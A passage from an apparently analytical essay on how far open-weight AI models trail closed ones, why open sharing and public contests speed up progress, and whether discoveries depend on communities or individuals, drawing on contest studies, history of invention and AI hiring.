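Two problems with the private figures make the gap look larger than it is. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions away from the developers, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. Some "private" questions have also reached closed laboratories. OpenAI, for example, has had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Closed models may still have a bigger lead in everyday work than on any benchmark, because their makers have more business customers and get more feedback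 from real use. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could use this feedback directly in reinforcement learning.

On both public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets of tests are entirely separate, so their agreement is better evidence of a growing gap than the change in Epoch AI's figure from three months to four.

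### The gap depends on the skill

In AISI's tests, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model from four months earlier. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it matched a closed model from seven months earlier. Earlier open models had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap in hacking skills seems to have narrowed. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but was still well behind the strongest closed American models.

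Even among composite scores, the measured lag varies because each score combines different tests. On SemiAnalysis's measure, which gives equal weight to four benchmarks, open models took seven and a half months to match GPT-4o, with DeepSeek-V3. On Epoch AI's scale, they took 71 days, with Llama 3.1 405B.

scaling01 found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, trailed the leading models by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the main Artificial Analysis index. On ECI, where its preliminary score was 155.5, it trailed by 4.4 to 5.3 months. Kimi K3 is very good at programming, and tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which may partly explain the smaller gap there. Developers can also see which tasks a popular index includes and train for them. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

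Artificial Analysis often changes the tests in its main index, so Raschka used a fixed version to compare models from different years. On that version Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, about twice as long as on the main index. Part of the difference may be because scaling01 counted from Moonshot's announcement and Raschka from the day the weights became available. The research firm RedMonk found that the time between announcement and release has generally grown, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1.

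Raschka's December figure also describes a single date, soon after a strong open release. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in early November, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, and the best closed model had 368 points against Kimi's 337. Earlier in the year, Dborin had used Artificial Analysis scores in *Prediction* to forecast that a frontier open model would be released on 3 December, but on Raschka's scale open models were still three months behind on that date.

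### Models that outsiders cannot test

Closed laboratories sometimes finish a model well before they release it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. Followers therefore take longer to match such a model if the time is measured from when the laboratory first has it rather than from its release. scaling01 adds that American laboratories test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could hide another month of the American lead.

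Most of these estimates are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leaders were at the level of today's best follower. If a leader makes a sudden jump, followers may need much longer to match it, but the estimates won't include that delay until they have caught up. To estimate the delay in advance, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' ECI scores to the estimated level of Mythos Preview. The trend line reached that level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch, compared with a backward-looking gap of about five months for Kimi K3. The forecast assumes that progress continues at the same rate.

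A model that matches the leaders' scores may still be too large for some users to run. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup needs at least 64 specialised processors, as Tom's Hardware notes. The best open model that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

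### Weeks for a technique, months for a model

A developer can adopt a technique quickly and still release a model that is far behind the leading ones. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, which Z.ai adopted within about 140 days. But GLM-5 scores 146.6 on the ECI, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed 301 days before GLM-5 came out, so by the simple count it was about ten months behind.

A leading model combines many techniques, some of them unpublished, with a lot of compute, suitable training data and long post-training. A group can read about one improvement and test it on a small model within weeks, but it then has only one of these parts. Even a group that knew all the techniques would need time to train its own large model, while the leader would be working on its next model.

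The time a follower takes to catch up depends on more than how fast techniques spread. It gets shorter if the follower buys more processors or trains on answers from the leader's model, and longer if the leader spends much more on its next model, so a four-month gap doesn't mean that techniques take four months to spread.

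## Why open sharing speeds up improvement

The techniques in a leading model are rarely the work of one group. Muon began as an entry in a speed contest, Moonshot fixed it for use in large models, and other developers adapted Moonshot's version. How quickly techniques improve this way depends largely on how easily each group can build on the last group's result. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) argues that this ease explains more of machine learning's recent speed than any particular invention does.

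### Data, running code and a public score

Donoho names three conditions for what he calls frictionless reproducibility. Researchers share their data. They share code that others can run at once to get the same result. And they compete in public challenges, where everyone works on the same task, a program scores the entries, and a leaderboard ranks them. In a field that meets all three conditions, a researcher who hears of a new result can rerun the experiment within minutes, change something and see whether the score goes up.

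Under the older standard, a good paper came with some of its code and data, and readers worked out the rest. They often ran into steps the paper had left out or choices the original researchers had made by hand. Donoho recalls that success in reproducing a result was always in doubt, and that experienced researchers came to distrust almost everything other groups reported. Code that runs removes most of that doubt, so people can spend their time improving a result instead of rebuilding it.

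Without shared data, outsiders can't check a score or try to beat it. This is common in clinical research, where people may publish their algorithm and define the task, but only a few approved researchers see the patients' records. Without shared code, contestants learn who won but not how the winning entry works. Donoho's examples are Netflix's million-dollar contest for predicting film ratings and the biometric contests, such as face recognition, that the US military's research agency DARPA paid for. A winning entry may be just a set of lucky adjustments, and nobody outside the team can find out. Without a challenge, researchers can rerun each other's work but have no common target. Donoho had not expected challenges to matter so much, and says he accepted their importance against his inclinations.

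By this standard, most open-weight models, including R1, are only partly open. Jordan's speed contest for small models meets all three conditions, which helps explain why contestants built on one another's records so quickly.

Donoho argues mostly from examples, and one of them partly weakens his case. CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has run since 1994 and, in his view, has followed the three rules rigorously. Scores improved gradually for years, then jumped when DeepMind entered with far more computing power than anyone else. The contest gave DeepMind a well-defined problem and a public test, but sharing did not produce the jump on its own. Donoho also expected closed laboratories' advantage from scale to be temporary, but three years later, open-weight models still trail closed ones by several months.

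### How speech and language research got its contests

Public challenges are much older than deep learning. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes how they took hold in speech and language research. During the AI boom that began in the 1970s, researchers promised more in each grant proposal than in the last, and declared the earlier problems solved. Funding then collapsed, until Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted it in the mid-1980s by insisting on evaluation. Church and Hestness think no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

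Church had seen why sponsors might want a score. When he began writing software to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, people told him that the field had already solved this and every other problem of syntax. In 1988 he presented a program that actually worked when tested. He was nervous about tackling something so basic, but the audience liked it.

From 1987, DARPA organized most of its speech and language research around common tasks with a formal score. According to an abstract from the AAAS (2011) annual meeting, this approach began as protection against fraud. Its most important effects may have been to make it easier for newcomers to join and to speed up communication between researchers. Few papers on language processing had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did ten years later.

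In a commentary on Nightingale, a medical-data platform, Papyan, Donoho and Donoho describe the biometric contests. NIST, the US standards institute, prepared the data, and contestants returned year after year. After about 5 to 10 years, their programs typically came close to or surpassed human performance. Because this happened with several kinds of model, often well before deep learning, the three researchers credit the contest format rather than any one technology.

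But Donoho elsewhere uses DARPA's biometric contests to illustrate how a lack of shared code holds a field back. A common dataset and a score were evidently enough for steady progress in those contests. Shared code might have made progress faster, but we can't tell by how much from contests in which everyone kept their methods secret. Measuring the difference requires contests that were open at some times and closed at others.

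### Fresh starts and refinements

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, found such contests while studying how often people set records. They collected 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks from nine domains: superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks, biomedical challenges, two data-science platforms, programming contests, Formula 1 racing, and laboratory experiments in which chains of people tried to improve a wheel. The data are very uneven, with about 85% of the solutions coming from Kaggle, one of the data-science platforms. The AI set has 10,439 algorithms for 385 tasks, or about 27 per task. Still, Yin and Wang found the same patterns in every domain, so Kaggle's size alone can't explain them.

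An attempt counts as a record if it beats every earlier attempt at the same task. Records come in bursts, with long stretches of failure between them. A field that has not set a record for a long time will probably need many more attempts to set one. The number of records grows more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than it would if people were guessing.

Yin and Wang explain all this with a small mathematical model. A solution has many components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its overall score is a weighted sum of these. There are two ways to make an attempt:

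- In a fresh start, someone draws new random scores for all the components and ignores every earlier solution.
- In a refinement, someone takes the best known solution, draws a new random score for one component and leaves the rest alone. After a success, the work moves on to the next component.

If people only make fresh starts, new records soon become very rare. The second attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of records after n attempts is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n, the natural logarithm of n.

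Refinement goes better, as a simplified version of the argument shows. If a component's current score is a random draw, the chance that k new draws all fail to beat it is 1/(k + 1). Half of all components therefore improve on the first try, while one in a hundred is still unbeaten after 99. Averaged over easy and hard components, a success takes about ln n tries, so n tries produce roughly n/ln n improvements. The same reasoning explains the bursts. After a success, people turn to a new component with a good chance of a quick gain, whereas a long run of failures suggests that the current component is already hard to beat.

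With p as the share of attempts that are refinements, Yin and Wang's formula for the expected number of records is roughly

records ≈ p · n / ln n + (1 − p) · ln n

For n = 1,000, ln n is about 6.9 and n/ln n is about 145. If half the attempts are refinements, the formula gives 0.5 × 145 + 0.5 × 6.9, or about 76 records. If none are, it gives about 7.

| Share of refinements (p) | Records after 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
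|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 21 | 117 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 76 | 547 |
| 1 | 22 | 145 | 1,086 |

These rows are useful for comparing growth. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 adds about two records if everyone starts afresh, and hundreds if half the attempts are refinements. The figures are not forecasts for a real contest, because Yin and Wang drop constants and keep only the terms that show how the total grows. Even the simplest case is slightly off, since the exact sum for 1,000 fresh starts is 7.5.

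Openness affects the result through p. When everyone can see the best solution, everyone can refine it. If its owner hides it, the others can refine their own weaker solutions, which seldom produces a new best, or start again and try to beat one they haven't seen.

The model's main predictions, about how records bunch together and how their number grows, are the same for any p above zero. Its good fit to the nine domains therefore doesn't show how much refining went on in a field, or whether more sharing would have helped. The evidence for this claim about openness comes from two further tests.

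### What happened when contestants could see the best entry

The first test uses 19 programming contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012 (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*). Each contest lasted a week and set a problem too hard for any program to solve exactly in that time, so entries could always be improved. Entries were scored automatically, and as soon as an entry had a score, everyone could read and copy its code. The prizes were small, such as a T-shirt, and people competed mainly for reputation.

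Each contest had about 2,500 entries, and roughly 150 of them (6%) took the lead. If every entry had been a fresh start, about eight would have taken the lead. The contestants must therefore have gained a great deal from building on earlier entries.

The first six contests were open from the beginning. From 2004, contestants saw only their own entries for the first two days, and then the organizers opened everything. Yin and Wang compared this hidden phase with the first two days of the earlier contests and with the open phase that followed it. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases over the same interval.

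This is good evidence, though the organizers did not assign the rules at random, and the earlier contests had different problems and entrants. Comparing phases of the same contest avoids these differences but introduces other problems. By the third day the best entry is harder to beat, which should slow improvement in the open phase. But contestants also suddenly gain access to two days of other people's hidden work, which could produce a burst of records that wouldn't last if sharing were always open.

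Yin and Wang's second test used data-science contests in which competitors kept their solutions private, so only the current record holder could refine the best one. The model predicts that the holder's chance of setting another record at the nth attempt falls in proportion to 1/ln n, and everyone else's in proportion to 1/n. Between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, the holder's chance should halve, while the others' should drop to a hundredth of what it was. In the data, the rate at which holders set new records stayed nearly constant over long stretches, and the others' rate fell roughly as predicted.

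Part of this difference may be due to skill. The record holder is probably one of the best competitors, and as the record rises, weaker competitors can no longer beat it, even if access makes no difference. The MathWorks contests are a better test of openness because their rules changed for everyone.

Yin and Wang suggest that the same forces apply to frontier AI. A closed laboratory can keep refining the best model, while its rivals have to surpass a model they cannot inspect. Yin and Wang did not test this on laboratories, and the comparison with contests is loose, because a laboratory's rivals can use its model and read some of its research.

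### Small gains and single scores

Yin and Wang count records without measuring how much each one improved on the last, so 2.3 times as many records need not mean 2.3 times as much progress. Openness could mostly add trivial gains.

In the contests Miu and colleagues studied, the final winner scored on average 40 times better than the first entry. They divided the entries that took the lead into tweaks, which closely resembled the previous leader, and leaps, which did not. The average leap gained 0.0033 on a standardized scale and the average tweak 0.0003, but there were 16 winning tweaks for every winning leap, and together those 16 gained about 0.0048. By this rough calculation, tweaks supplied more than half of the total improvement. The gains varied enormously around these averages, so the split could be quite different in any one contest.

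The size of the gains also depends on what the score measures. Programming contests have a single agreed score, which general-purpose models lack. Church and Hestness, who favour evaluation, worry that their field's literature has become "a giant leaderboard" with little discussion of why anything works. They describe a large gap between results in academic contests and performance on the tasks that sponsors care about. For example, speech-recognition programs had reached error rates within the range of human disagreement on one well-known set of telephone calls, but Church and Hestness did not think this made the programs as good as people. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, quoted by Gelman in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, finds it hard to tell how much of machine learning's apparent success comes from fitting the standard tests too closely.

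One remedy is to base the score on a wider range of tests. In the late 1980s, computer makers could publish speeds for whichever programs ran best on their own machines. The SPEC benchmark, founded in 1988, had them run the same broad set of programs and report one average, so a machine that was fast at only one kind of work no longer looked fast overall. The ECI also combines many tests. Another remedy is to try the winning technique in a different setting, as Moonshot did with Muon. This is easier when the code is public.

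Such checks work well for an optimizer, which is meant to reach a given result with less computation. They work less well for qualities such as good judgement or honesty, which nobody knows how to capture in one number. The case for open contests is therefore stronger for techniques than for whole models.

### Paying for work that rivals can copy

If everyone can copy a solution the moment it appears, people have less reason to spend money and time finding it. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested this with a field experiment. They randomly divided 733 people into groups, which worked for two weeks on an algorithm for a computational biology problem. In some groups, everyone could see and reuse all intermediate solutions immediately, while in others nobody could see anyone else's solutions until the end.

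The worry was justified, since more people took part and worked harder when solutions stayed hidden until the end. But much of that extra effort went into weaker approaches, according to Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the experiment. The groups that shared early got better solutions with less effort, so the gains from reuse outweighed the lost effort. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that this result may not hold elsewhere. The groups had to be so large that the researchers could do little replication, and Innovation Growth Lab puts the whole prize pool at $18,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model.

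Researchers are most likely to keep sharing when their rewards don't depend on secrecy. In the Human Genome Project, more than a thousand scientists agreed to publish DNA sequences within 24 hours of discovery, in return for guaranteed funding. Celera, a competing company, relied on patents and contracts instead. Papyan and colleagues say that every successful challenge they know of offered some reward, whether prize money, research grants or, for the Toronto team that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, very well-paid jobs.

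A company that hopes to earn back the cost of a training run has a reason to keep its work secret. One reader of Gelman's blog objected that Donoho's account is naive, because firms will keep their code secret whenever they expect to gain more that way than by sharing it. That seems right, and it fits von Hippel's explanation of why steelmakers shared ordinary know-how but could be expected to guard a decisive advantage. A firm can still publish a cheap improvement to an optimizer and benefit from what others add to it. The contest evidence supports sharing of that kind, but we can learn very little from it about whether a laboratory would pay for its next large model if it had to give the results away.

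### When everyone improves the same leader

Copying also narrows the range of approaches people try. In the MathWorks contests, half of all entries were almost identical to the current leader, with a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. New code made up at least half the lines in only 3.8% of entries, and entries became less varied as each contest went on. Miu and colleagues warn that people may keep polishing a leading solution because so much work has already gone into it, even though a neglected approach might have turned out better. Boudreau and Lakhani likewise found that early disclosure reduced experimentation.

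The method everyone works on may not be the best one available. Donoho describes how Seurat, a software package for analysing which genes are active in single cells, became compulsory in practice within a few meetings he had with a colleague. He concluded that researchers chose it over many competing tools mainly because newcomers could easily run it on their own data and its pictures looked good. He suspects something similar in machine learning, where researchers neglect older methods based on decision trees, perhaps because the shared code for deep learning is more polished.

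Yin and Wang's formula can't show how serious this problem is, because their model assumes that every solution has an unlimited supply of components that people can improve one at a time. Refinement therefore never reaches a dead end, and the model predicts the most records for a field in which nobody tries anything new. This odd result comes from the assumption rather than from the data.

Sharing feeds new approaches as well as small adjustments. In the MathWorks contests, winning entries that took a new approach drew directly on about three recent entries on average, compared with about two for winning entries that made small adjustments, so many of the new approaches put existing code to a new use. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), a later study of the same contests, found that most progress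 came from people who switched between copying and inventing. People who habitually copied or only invented contributed less.

A short delay before sharing can also help. MathWorks' later rules made contestants work alone for two days before they could read each other's code, which gave different ideas time to develop before everyone settled on one. Research groups that work privately and then publish do something similar without planning it, but a group that never publishes leaves others to repeat its failures.

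## Communal work or individual insight

In the MathWorks contests, somebody had to write each new entry before others could improve it. Historians and sociologists of science have long disagreed about how much it matters who makes such a contribution. On the communal view, it hardly matters. Once a field has the necessary knowledge and tools, and enough people are working on the problem, someone else would soon make the discovery if the original discoverer were absent. On the opposing view, a few people see possibilities their colleagues miss, and without them discoveries would have come much later or the field would have gone in another direction.

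### The case that someone else would have found it

The main evidence for the communal view is that people often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such cases. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) described discoveries as "virtually inevitable" once knowledge and tools accumulate and enough researchers turn to the problem. He added that scholars had been rediscovering this idea for at least a century and a half.

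Merton had gone further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his proposal that all discoveries are multiples in principle, even those that only one person ever made. News of a discovery stops other people from looking for it, so a discovery made only once might otherwise have been made again. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished, and later scientists made the same discoveries independently.

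A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the writer Brian Potter therefore started from a general list of about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, and looked for other inventors of each. He found more than one plausible effort for 105 of them (55%), and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38%). Seven men in four countries, for example, discovered stainless steel independently. The 55% figure is generous, since it includes ideas that nobody could yet build, such as a 1926 patent for a kind of transistor. Even so, it is well below the share implied by *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, in which the legal scholar Mark Lemley concludes from surveys of important technologies that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time.

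In 1983, the economist Robert Allen described a more thoroughly communal process, which he called collective invention. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) summarizes his example, the ironmakers of Cleveland in northern England between 1850 and 1875. These firms spent little on research, but when one built a blast furnace, it told its competitors how it had done so and how well the furnace worked. The firms gradually built taller furnaces and blew in hotter air, so they needed less fuel. Each step was small, and any one firm could probably have dropped out without much effect on the result.

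Von Hippel explained why engineers trade secrets of modest value. Bessen and Nuvolari (2019), in *Diffusing New Technology Without Dissipating Rents*, explain why a firm may lose nothing by sharing even when it gets nothing back. Suppose the old process costs £10 a ton and the new one £7, and the firms using the new process can't yet supply the whole market. The market still needs the old producers, so the price stays near £10, and every user of the new process earns about £3 a ton (ignoring the cost of capital), whether or not its rivals also improve. In the three nineteenth-century industries they studied, sharing largely stopped once the new technology had replaced the old.

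Donoho applies the communal view to machine learning. Deep learning became prominent in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, and the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, followed in 2017. Donoho argues that if neither had taken off, data sharing, code sharing and public contests could still have produced many striking improvements through other methods. He notes that contests had already succeeded with several older technologies, and that researchers have since found a different architecture that could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012.

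The second reason is weaker than the first, because it shows that another approach was possible but not that anyone would have tried it in time. Nobody entered that other architecture in 2012, and researchers found it after years of heavy investment that AlexNet's win had helped attract.

### How soon is "soon"?

Independent discovery is far less common in ordinary research than lists of famous inventions suggest. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several estimates of the rate. In a 1966 survey of scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every finished protein model in a shared database, 2.9% of proteins involved more than one team. Disputes at the US patent office over who had invented something first affected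 about 0.02% of patents.

If someone else has a constant chance p of finding an idea each year, the chance that someone finds it within t years is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. Clancy uses this to estimate how long the world would have waited for an idea if its discoverer had dropped out. The 2.5% in the table is close to the measured rates if a project takes a year. He uses 10% to illustrate an important idea that attracts more people, and 75% is the annual rate needed for a 50% chance within six months.

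| Yearly chance that someone else finds it | Within 6 months | Within 2 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1% | 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 5% | 19% | 88% |
| 75% | 50% | 94% | Almost certain |

Important ideas attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular target drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. This probably explains most of the difference between Clancy's low rates and Potter's high ones. Clancy concludes that the central ideas of science are robust, but the more minor ones are not.

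A historian can call a discovery inevitable if someone else would have made it within ten or twenty years. Among AI laboratories, a lead often lasts a few months, and a delay of even two years spans several generations of models. The communal view can therefore be right about the history of science even if individuals often decide races between companies.

Wars and closed borders give a better test, because they keep news from spreading. After the First World War broke out, scientists cited work from the other side 85% less than before the war. Clancy reports that the topics of the two sides' papers also moved further apart each year until the war ended. If discoveries were simply waiting to be made, both sides should have gone on finding much the same things. Something similar happened in mathematics during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem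 for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

These cases show that a whole community can miss something for decades, which is a problem for Merton's view, but they don't show that finding it takes a genius. Andrei Kolmogorov started an important line of Soviet probability theory in the 1930s, but he also trained a school of students who carried it on, and America lacked the whole school, not just him.

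### Independent discovery or quick copying?

A second success counts as evidence for the communal view only if it would have happened without the first. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed processes for hardening rubber, but Hancock apparently began after he obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Potter tried to exclude such cases but admits he often couldn't be sure.

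The problem is worse in machine learning, where news travels in days. Diffusion models, which turn noise into pictures, are a good example. In March 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed adding noise to data step by step until nothing else was left, and training a model to reverse each step. In July 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a similar method by a different route. They trained a network to estimate the "score", the direction in which a small change to a noisy image most increases its probability. In June 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel produced high-quality images with the 2015 approach and showed how closely the two methods are related. If σ is the amount of noise in an image, the score is minus the expected noise divided by σ, so a network that predicts the noise has in effect learned the score.

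Two groups therefore arrived at nearly the same mathematics by different routes, which favours the communal view. But the second group did so four years later and could read the first group's paper. The 2020 researchers drew on both groups' work. We therefore can't infer from this case what Song and Ermon would have done if the 2015 paper had never appeared.

Reasoning models came out much closer together. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, followed by Alibaba on 28 November and Google on 19 December. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot had trained its model with rewards for correct final answers and without PPO's extra prediction network.

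DeepSeek and Moonshot could not have copied these choices from each other's reports, which came out at the same time. So once people know that a problem has a solution, several capable groups can find much the same one within months. But all of these models appeared after o1-preview, so OpenAI may have influenced the groups even if they did not influence each other. The dates are consistent with reasoning models being about to appear anyway, and also with OpenAI's announcement persuading everyone else to devote compute to the idea.

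### The case for individuals

The opposing view is that a good idea is often public for years before anyone recognises its value. Laboratories have many more ideas than they can test on a large model, so somebody has to choose. Suppose a laboratory has 100 plausible ideas, five of which would improve a large model, and enough compute for ten full-scale tests. Picking at random would find an average of 0.5 useful ideas. A researcher whose picks work one time in five would find an average of two. These numbers are invented, but they show why modestly better judgement can matter a great deal when a laboratory can run only a few tests. On this view, a few people have such judgement, and others can't acquire it by reading a paper.

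The second part of the argument is that people take unwritten know-how with them when they change jobs. Their old employer still has the code but may no longer know why it was written that way.

Some of the best support for this comes from collective invention. Bessen and Nuvolari found that new technologies in the nineteenth-century industries they studied often spread slowly because few people had the practical skill to build, install, operate and maintain them. Skilled people were scarce even though competitors shared a great deal of information.

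The history of the steam engine also offers support for both views, since it includes James Watt's individual insight and the shared work of Cornish mining engineers. Engineers rated an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot by burning a bushel of coal. John Smeaton took the existing design, varied one part at a time on a small model, and by 1772 had almost doubled the duty to about 9.5 million. Watt changed the design itself by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. Nuvolari reports that this raised the duty first to 18 million and eventually to 26 million. In the early nineteenth century, the Cornish engineers improved steam pumping much further by sharing their results.

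People are valued for both judgement and know-how, but know-how gives much less support to the idea of rare insight. Someone who knows why a training run failed is valuable because they were there, and a colleague who was also there could do the same job. Unwritten know-how therefore explains why a rival takes longer to match a model, but not why a field would miss an idea altogether.

### The hiring contest of 2025

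Companies evidently believe that individuals matter, because they pay to recruit them. In June 2025, Meta reorganized its AI work around a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It brought in Alexandr Wang to lead the group as part of a $14.3 billion deal with his company, Scale AI, according to Fortune (2025). The deal also gave Meta a 49% stake in Scale AI, so the price covered much more than hiring Wang. Fortune also reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI researchers Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren had signed on.

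Figures for individual pay are much less certain than the price of the Scale AI deal. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) repeats a New York Times report that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, would receive $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Wired reported packages of up to $300 million, and a Meta spokesman called such statements false. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged signing-bonus offers of up to $100 million, but Altman runs a competitor, and the offers don't show what anyone was paid.

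Even if the Deitke figure is right, Meta may not have thought him irreplaceable. The package comes to $62.5 million a year. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing would recover that if the researcher made its computing 0.7% more productive. A company might also pay to learn what its rivals know, or to keep someone from working for them. High pay makes sense even if a star researcher only finds things a few months before others would have, because in this business a few months are worth a lot of money.

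Meta partly caught up after a lukewarm response to its Llama 4 models, whose team it later dissolved. Muse Spark, which it released in the spring of 2026, was about two months behind on Epoch AI's scale, compared with about five for Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot, which has far less money. The new hires might have gained Meta at most about three months. But Meta also had more processors than Moonshot, had bought a stake in a large data supplier, and had cut about 600 jobs in its AI divisions, any of which could explain some of the difference.

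OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, after the four researchers had left, and it scored higher than Muse Spark. If the four had been indispensable, their departure should have held OpenAI back, and outsiders can see no sign that it did. But OpenAI may have kept enough people who knew the same things, or the model might have been better if the four had stayed. We can't tell which from one reorganization, because there is no comparable company that did without the hiring.

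### What is found, or only when and by whom

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Merton wrote in the 1961 paper that one scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, so in his account exceptional people speed up discovery. Most people who stress individuals would accept that the world would have had calculus without Newton, since Leibniz developed it too. The two sides still disagree about whether individuals also change what a field finds.

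For machine learning, the answer depends on whether the question is about capabilities or techniques. Donoho argues that computers would have learned to recognize images one way or another. But he also thinks that if someone had entered a different architecture in the 2012 ImageNet competition, it might have attracted the same investment and produced its own generations of descendants. If so, the people who built AlexNet strongly influenced which methods people use today, even if they had little effect on how well computers can see. This position seems the most plausible, though it can't be tested.

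Sudden departures could provide better evidence. A study could take researchers who left because of, for instance, illness or a refused visa, and follow their line of work both at the old laboratory and elsewhere. Sudden departures are more useful because researchers who choose when to go may leave when their project has finished or stalled. If colleagues carried on at the same pace, the person was replaceable. If the laboratory fell behind while others made the same advance on time, the departure changed only who found it. If the advance came late everywhere, the departure delayed it, and if nobody took up the idea for many years, the departure probably changed what the field found. Clancy suggests a similar test for mathematics, counting how many of the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had a Western equivalent.

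Ideas that people ignored for a long time are a second source of evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes how Potter, with help from Anthropic's Claude, searched systematically for inventions that people could have made much earlier and found few. Powered flight needed a light, strong engine, so it only became feasible in the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, a delay of about 15 years, though prompt by the blog's standards. Five years passed before anyone got high-quality images out of the method in the 2015 paper on reversing noise, although everyone in the field could read it.

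Such lists, however, contain only ideas that somebody eventually took up, so an important idea that everyone has missed cannot appear on them. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people work on them. Potter replies that his list includes inventions of that kind and still has a high rate of multiples, but concedes that this is weak evidence until someone separates those inventions from the rest.

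AI laboratories could use their own records to measure how often machine-learning techniques are discovered independently. Each laboratory has unpublished discoveries, much like those in Cavendish's papers. For each one, it could note whether an outside group later published the same technique, and after how many months. It would have to leave out cases in which a former employee took the idea to the outside group. This measure would be better than one based on lists of famous inventions because it would also count the ideas nobody else has found.

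## How much shared techniques add to capability

Techniques are only one source of a model's capability. Developers also use more compute every year, and two companies with the same compute and published techniques can still produce quite different models. Researchers have tried to separate these sources by comparing hundreds of models.

### Dividing a score between compute and technique

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected test scores and training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for lucky guesses. They estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, then fitted this regression, in which y is a model's score:

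ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The left side is the log-odds of the score. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3, so going from 88% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 73%. The terms on the right work as follows:

- **Compute.** Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.
- **Period.** This is what models from a later period gain over earlier ones with the same compute and the same kind of developer. It measures shared progress. The last of three periods, from mid-2024 to March 2025, is 0.69 above the first.
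- **Developer.** This is a company's advantage over small developers in the same period with the same compute. Mertens and colleagues call it "secret sauce", and it can include private data, engineering skill or a stronger model used as a teacher.
- **Model.** This is whatever the other terms fail to explain about one particular model.

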